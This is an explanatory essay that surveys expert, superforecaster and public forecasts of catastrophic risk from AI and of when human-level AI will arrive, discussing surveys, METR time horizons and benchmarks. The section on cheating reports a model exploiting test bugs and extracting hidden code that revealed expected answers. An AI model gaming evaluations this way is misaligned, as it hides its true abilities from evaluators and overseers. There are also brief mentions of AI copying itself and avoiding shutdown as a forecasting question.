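Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from much more capable AI would forecast the same pattern. These believers also overestimated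 how worried other people were, which is harder to explain without bias.

The disagreement may also have persisted for practical reasons. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by the time it arrived.

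The "experts" were an unusual group too. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long taken AI risk seriously. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, saw only some of the teams but noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

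### Eight more weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in spring 2023 with 22 people, half of them very worried about AI and half sceptical. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they spent eight weeks reading, talking on video calls and looking for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

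By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap.

They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even the answer to this question would close the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

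Despite their different headline figures, the two groups gave similar answers to some questions. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected that by 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

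Many sceptics assume that the world changes slowly, so a sceptic who gives 0.12% doesn't necessarily think superintelligence would be safe. The worried participants started from something closer to the second-species argument, noting that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

### Who has been right so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that were resolved first. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025.

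Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that the pattern had continued, with superforecasters and the general public underestimating progress the most.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw, so the results don't show that the worried experts were right about the danger.

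Superforecasters' estimates are low partly because they expect slow progress. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. When the organisers asked participants after the tournament to assume that it would arrive by then, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts.

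Assuming that AGI would exist by 2070 reduced the gap between the two groups from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of their disagreement seems to be about what would happen once AGI existed, though the question that assumed AGI didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. AGI could also arrive as late as 2069 under that assumption, which would leave little time for a disaster before 2100. Superforecasters raised their estimate to 3% when the question covered the period up to 2200.

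### What if progress is fast?

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked again about an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, but this time told respondents to assume either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

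| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A single p(doom) combines a belief about how fast AI will improve with a belief about how dangerous that would be. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 4%. Anna thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, and she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%). Ben puts it at 4% either way. If progress turns out to be rapid, Anna should raise her estimate to 10%, but Ben has no reason to change his.

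In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

This doesn't mean slowing AI down would reduce the risk from 10% to 2%. A world where progress slows because researchers run out of ideas may be safer than one where governments restrict AI and a less careful developer continues in secret. The panel also answered before news of the Hugging Face break-in, which might have changed some experts' minds.

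To turn conditional forecasts into an overall one, you need to know how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. This is not the probability of rapid progress, because someone could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute originally reported the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism.

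The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts' overall estimate of the chance of disaster is 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 5% chance by 2050. The lower figure probably doesn't mean experts have become less worried, because the two panels contain different people and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism.

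Superforecasters on the 2026 panel were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. This suggests that superforecasters in 2022 doubted that AI could cause enormous harm more than they doubted that it would cause harm at all.

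Rapid progress would also bring larger benefits. The tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about those benefits instead of repeating the questions on catastrophe. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Raising the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by eight percentage points adds at least 64 million expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million lives a year would take more than fifty years to make up for that, though AI would presumably save lives in other ways too.

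### What do safety specialists think?

People who work on preventing these disasters give much higher probabilities. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked guests how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

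The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include risks such as nuclear war. Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely. Another didn't count a future run by AI as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

An earlier survey shows how hard it is to track specialists' opinions over time. In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 20% for the same outcome caused by too little technical safety research. Neither question specified a time frame.

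Another survey of specialists at about the same time got 75 responses, with a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its question included misuse, which should have made the answers higher. One likely reason for the lower median is that MIRI staff, whose median in the first survey was 70%, made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in that survey but only 1 of 43 in this one. This survey also offered fourteen answer options below 10% and just two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

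The difference between 30% in 2021 and 25% in 2026 is no evidence that specialists have become less worried, because the results of two surveys of overlapping groups in the same year differed by far more.

Even specialists can misjudge their colleagues' views. The MIRI researcher predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a drastic loss caused by unsolved safety problems above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who roughly fitted that description, 58% did. Karger and colleagues found the same mistake among the tournament's most worried participants.

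Self-selection is a bigger problem here than in surveys of AI researchers in general, because few people devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely. The summit's organisers also chose whom to invite, and one critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking in the field. But some of the people he and others considered underrepresented, such as those close to MIRI, tend to be even more worried.

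The way superforecasters are selected also favors a habit of predicting little change, which fails when something unprecedented happens. They qualify by doing well on short-term questions, and on many of these the safest prediction is that nothing dramatic will happen. In the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change.

Forecasters outside this group can be more worried. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and see how accurate they were, the mean chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated).

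### Would other industries tolerate these risks?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 specialists judged most AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years, is a Delphi study. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then have a chance to revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts considered a world that carried on as usual and one that took practical, cost-effective precautions:

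| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (mean) | With precautions (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |

Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT research group behind the study, told MIT Sloan that risks this high would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. The study concludes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be unacceptable under many risk-governance frameworks.

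That is surely true of a 10% chance of a million deaths, but less obviously true of the study's financial threshold of $100 billion in losses. The researchers first set it at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five such years would pass $100 billion without anyone dying, and few people would compare that to a reactor meltdown. Since the experts may have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind, their answers support regulating AI more than they support expecting mass deaths.

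Adding the risks together would also be a mistake, because they overlap heavily. For example, a virus engineered with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe only if they were independent.

The experts rated only risks in their own areas, which may be the risks that worry them most, and some had volunteered for the study. The researchers acknowledge that forecasters with a proven record might have given lower and more accurate figures.

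### Which numbers can be compared?

| Group | Year | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
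| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Experts on the longitudinal panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
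| AI safety specialists | 2021 | The future is drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | None | 30% |
| Delphi study experts | 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | By 2030 | 22% (mean) |

Superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament are the easiest to compare, because they answered the same questions at the same time. The 2026 panel's figures for the deaths of over 10% of people can be compared with the tournament's. The panel's experts roughly match the 2022 superforecasters when they assume slow progress, and come close to the 2022 experts when they assume rapid progress. But the tournament's two groups were still far apart when both assumed AGI by 2070, so they disagreed about more than the speed of progress.

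AI researchers and safety leaders answered similar questions over similar periods, so the difference between 5% and 25% is meaningful, though the safety leaders' figure includes causes other than AI. The 2021 specialists' figure isn't comparable with the extinction forecasts, because it has no deadline and includes futures in which nobody dies. The Delphi figure is even less comparable, because a disaster that killed a million people would count as a catastrophe in that study, while the tournament required about 800 times as many deaths.

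## When do experts expect human-level AI?

Experts have changed their minds about when human-level AI will arrive far more than about how dangerous it would be. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, the organisers asked participants how soon machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Müller and Bostrom later obtained these unpublished results from the organisers.

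Their own respondents in 2012 and 2013 gave much earlier dates. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Participants in the AGI conferences gave 2040 as the year for a 50% chance, and the most-cited AI authors gave 2050. These figures exclude anyone who answered "never", as 4% did when asked about the 50% chance.

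Human-level AI could still fall well short of superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching human level, but only a 10% chance within two years. Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and the median answers were 60% within thirty years and 10% within two.

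Müller and Bostrom also warned that predictions of human-level AI tend to put it about 25 years away, whatever year people make them. If that were the whole story, the dates would slip by a year every year and tell us nothing. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit this pattern:

| Survey | Even odds that machines can do every task (HLMI) | Even odds that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
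| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the first survey, experts estimated that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was about 45 years away. By the third, their estimate had fallen to 24 years. Most of the drop came within one year, during which ChatGPT was released.

The researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was only one year. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since then. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general outlook on AI more than their expectations of what it would do soon, though tasks already expected within a few years couldn't have moved much earlier.

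### Every task but not every job

Together, the two 2023 forecasts imply that machines could probably do every task a nurse does by 2050, but probably couldn't do the job of nursing until the next century. The way Grace and colleagues asked the two questions may partly explain the gap.

People who got the question about occupations had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a difficult case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. People who got the question about tasks weren't asked to think of a difficult case, and may have pictured something more like a very good general assistant.

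The HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but the question about occupations did not. Anyone who expects wars or bans to delay AI should therefore give a later date for occupations, though this seems unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people. Both questions told them not to, but this is an easy mistake to make. Even RAND's April 2026 review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review, and people checked it.)

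None of this shows which date is better. The later date comes from people who had just thought about hard cases, which is usually a good idea before making a forecast. But *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that journalists and commentators have quoted the earlier date far more often.

### Where does 2047 come from?

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve and averaged the curves to get the survey's headline date, 2047, which need not be a year that any researcher gave.

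Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach given probabilities, and their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years. Their median answer for 20 years was 30%, and it didn't reach 50% until 40 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the first group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34. That 17-year gap is bigger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

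The 13-year change is probably still real, because both surveys used both versions of the question. Even the 34-year estimate from the more cautious version is shorter than the 37-year estimate from both versions combined in 2022.

The choice of curve has very little effect on the combined forecast. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed.

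Averaging matters much more. Suppose three researchers give these probabilities that HLMI will exist:

| | Anya | Bill | Chen | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 1% | 5% | 90% | 32% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 30% | 95% | 100% | 75% | 95% |

Chen's confidence raises the mean in 2040, and Anya's doubts lower it in 2100. The published forecast uses the mean, so it starts rising earlier and finishes later than one that uses the median. In the published forecast, the chance of full automation of labour doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

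Adamczewski used the median instead of the mean and combined the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations. He got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same answers can therefore give a 50% chance by 2047 or by 2073, depending on the method. He says he has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. Combining two contradictory answers also doesn't guarantee a sensible result.

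Researchers disagree widely about when full automation will arrive. A quarter of them gave it less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

### What do forecasters expect now?

The AI Impacts dates are from 2023, and several groups have made forecasts since. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies, policy specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers it gave in April and May 2026 to a question about AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the forecasts from Metaculus, an open forecasting website.

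AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a forecasting survey with 421 participants in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior and says most came through posts on X and a newsletter. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the participants' median date. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group's own latest forecast is in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

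| Forecasters | What they expect | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | A commercial system that beats a professional in the top tenth at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
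| Metaculus users, February 2026 | A system that passes four tests, including one of robotics | 2033 |
| AI Digest forecasters, 2025 | AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | 2027 |

The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median date of 2033 for AGI.

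The panel's dates are a little earlier than its overall forecast, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying by that figure gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. The dates are also for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after somebody builds it.

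Metaculus uses an awkward definition. 80,000 Hours points out that it requires robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of AI, but doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Lifland and colleagues also gave forecasts for AI that could automate all white-collar work, which is close to the panel's definition. They put the chance of its arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, while the panel's median expert gave only about a 20% chance by 2039. RAND's review also noted that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

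The people who run AI companies mostly agree with the AI Futures Project. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another co-founder, uses a lower standard called "minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. In November, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that minimal AGI will exist before 2028, according to Digg.

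Company leaders know what is in development, but they also want to sell shares and recruit staff. Some have been badly wrong. In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). But Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen.

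### The dates have moved in both directions

In 2020 Metaculus users expected AGI in about fifty years. By 2023 they expected a weaker form of human-like AI in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had predicted in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. But between early 2025 and February 2026, they pushed back their forecast for a stricter version of AGI by two years.

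The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. By the start of 2026, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of late 2029 for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, a less demanding milestone than replacing its researchers. In April he moved it to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

One reason was a measurement by METR, the organisation that tests AI models, of how long a programming task AI can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was doubling every four. A new model had also impressed him, so he decided that AI could replace the engineers once it could handle tasks lasting one year instead of three. This second change was mostly a judgement call, and it brings the date forward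 by about six months, because a threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings of four months each.

The group's dates barely changed in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace engineers. They also began using other evidence, including how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

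The jump to 2027 came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by then. They concluded that their model had been too slow, and they may be right. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the model's low odds are also a reason to check METR's estimate. Lifland's group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and said that its calculations might contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the conclusion. Its forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

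### Have the cautious forecasters been too slow?

Experts have clearly underestimated measurable progress in AI. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but 80,000 Hours notes that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

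AI Impacts has released results from its December 2024 survey. In one that Todd quotes, the median estimate among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Even if their date for mathematics was 28 years too late, their dates for AGI may not be. Mathematics has suited AI unusually well, and doing every office job requires much that no test measures. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

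The AI Digest survey shows that accurate short-term forecasts are little help in judging when human-level AI will arrive. As a group, its participants were about right on AI's test scores in 2025, which the AI Futures Project says would "naively" suggest human-level AI is on course for 2030. But participants who expected it by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later.

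In a 2025 panel study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Someone could agree with them and still expect human-level AI by 2035, because researchers might find a better method by then.

Whether progress since then counts against the 76% depends partly on what they took "current approaches" to mean. Todd attributes recent progress to training on huge amounts of data, further training by trial and error, giving models more time to compute an answer, and software that lets them work as agents. All four have kept working. Respondents who meant only the first could say that much of the progress came from the others, but those who meant all four now have a harder case to make, since AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October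 2026. Nobody has yet built AI that meets the panel's definition of AGI, so the 76% may still turn out to be right.

RAND's review found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and it gives this agreement extra weight because the methods are independent. They are not fully independent, since survey respondents and Metaculus users saw the same models come out and many of them read the same forecasts. The review also points out that nobody can check how accurately any of these methods predicts AGI, because no such forecast has yet come due. It advises governments to prepare for a range of dates and to agree in advance what would make them change their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help.

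### Does sooner mean more dangerous?

Expecting AGI sooner can raise a person's p(doom) even if they think AGI is no more dangerous than before. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe soon after it arrived, and a 50% chance that it will arrive this century. Their estimate of the risk this century is then 5%. If progress in AI convinces them that the chance of arrival is 90%, their estimate rises to 9%.

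Many people also think that AGI would be more dangerous if it came sooner, because people would have less time to prepare. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, warns that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It argues that society may need "the option to buy time" for security and oversight. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align an AI that is a better researcher than any human, and that if one appears soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it. Both problems might be solved by 2040, but probably not by next year.

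This reasoning depends on people using the extra years well. The timing won't matter much to someone who thinks alignment is either easy or impossible, because more time would make little difference. A few extra decades could even make things worse if they allowed many more companies and governments to build such systems.

In surveys, people who expect human-level AI sooner are sometimes also more worried about it. AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia were more worried than their colleagues, and they expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. But when the forecast for HLMI among all respondents moved 13 years closer, their median estimate of the danger did not change. On the 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did, yet 70% of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years,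 compared with 58% of the experts.

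## What evidence suggests that human-level AI is near?

People who expect human-level AI within a few years mostly point to how quickly AI has improved at long programming tasks and hard tests, and to signs that it is speeding up AI research. This evidence has become much stronger over the past year, but most of it concerns work that a computer can check automatically, unlike a lot of human work.

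### How long a task can AI complete?

METR proposed the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed experienced professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long professionals take on tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time.

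As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon comes from fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is how long a task takes a person and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The exponent *b* describes how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 17.4 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 3.1 hours. Those two figures imply that *b* is about 0.8, so the model should complete about 91% of one-hour tasks but only 34% of forty-hour ones, and it could not be relied on to finish two days' work.

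The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model also fails some tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's human testers were new to each task, so somebody who already knew the project would have been quicker.

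*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. A year earlier, the longest tasks models could complete took a person about five hours.

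A longer run of data gives a slower pace. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, over the whole period since 2019. Suppose it stood at 40 hours in November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or fifty times as long, so AI would need about 5.6 more doublings to reach it. The table shows when AI would reach that and two other lengths:

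| Length of task | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | January 2029 | October 2030 |

The projected date when AI could complete a year-long task shifts by more than a year depending on which doubling time is used. Nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete to count as human-level, or whether completing tasks of any length would be enough.

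The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their current value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that is only about four months of progress.

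Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them and over 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR did not trust any of the three figures.

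The length of a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures AI's abilities well enough to show whether they are improving exponentially.

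Very long tasks, however, could be easier than they look. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people usually divide a year-long project into smaller jobs and share them out. If AI could do the same, a system that reliably completed two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any length. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even fairly well, the dates in the table are too late.

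### Running out of exam questions

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath test, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, the best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in early 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, though Fable could use tools, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

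Scores like these exaggerate progress somewhat. Test makers look for questions that current models get wrong, so scores start near zero even when the models already know a great deal. Companies then train new models on similar problems. The best model in one subject also may not be the best in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

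AI's results on famous open problems are better evidence, because nobody chose these problems for being too hard for last year's models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists several recent results. AI constructed a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a force acts on the fluid. It also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, written in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. The paper also mentions candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how quickly computers can solve a standard logic problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps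 the best-known open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. These results make it hard to maintain that AI can only repeat what people already know.

### What happens when nobody can check the answer?

AI teaches itself well only where something can reliably check its work, as in mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues found that it improves itself most with a formal proof checker and least when a model assesses itself. They add that somebody also has to decide what is worth checking, and a better checker doesn't help with that.

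Progress has been uneven, as this would predict. Epoch AI found that AI's abilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which used a set-up that companies had not focused on in training, but there was too little earlier data to be sure.

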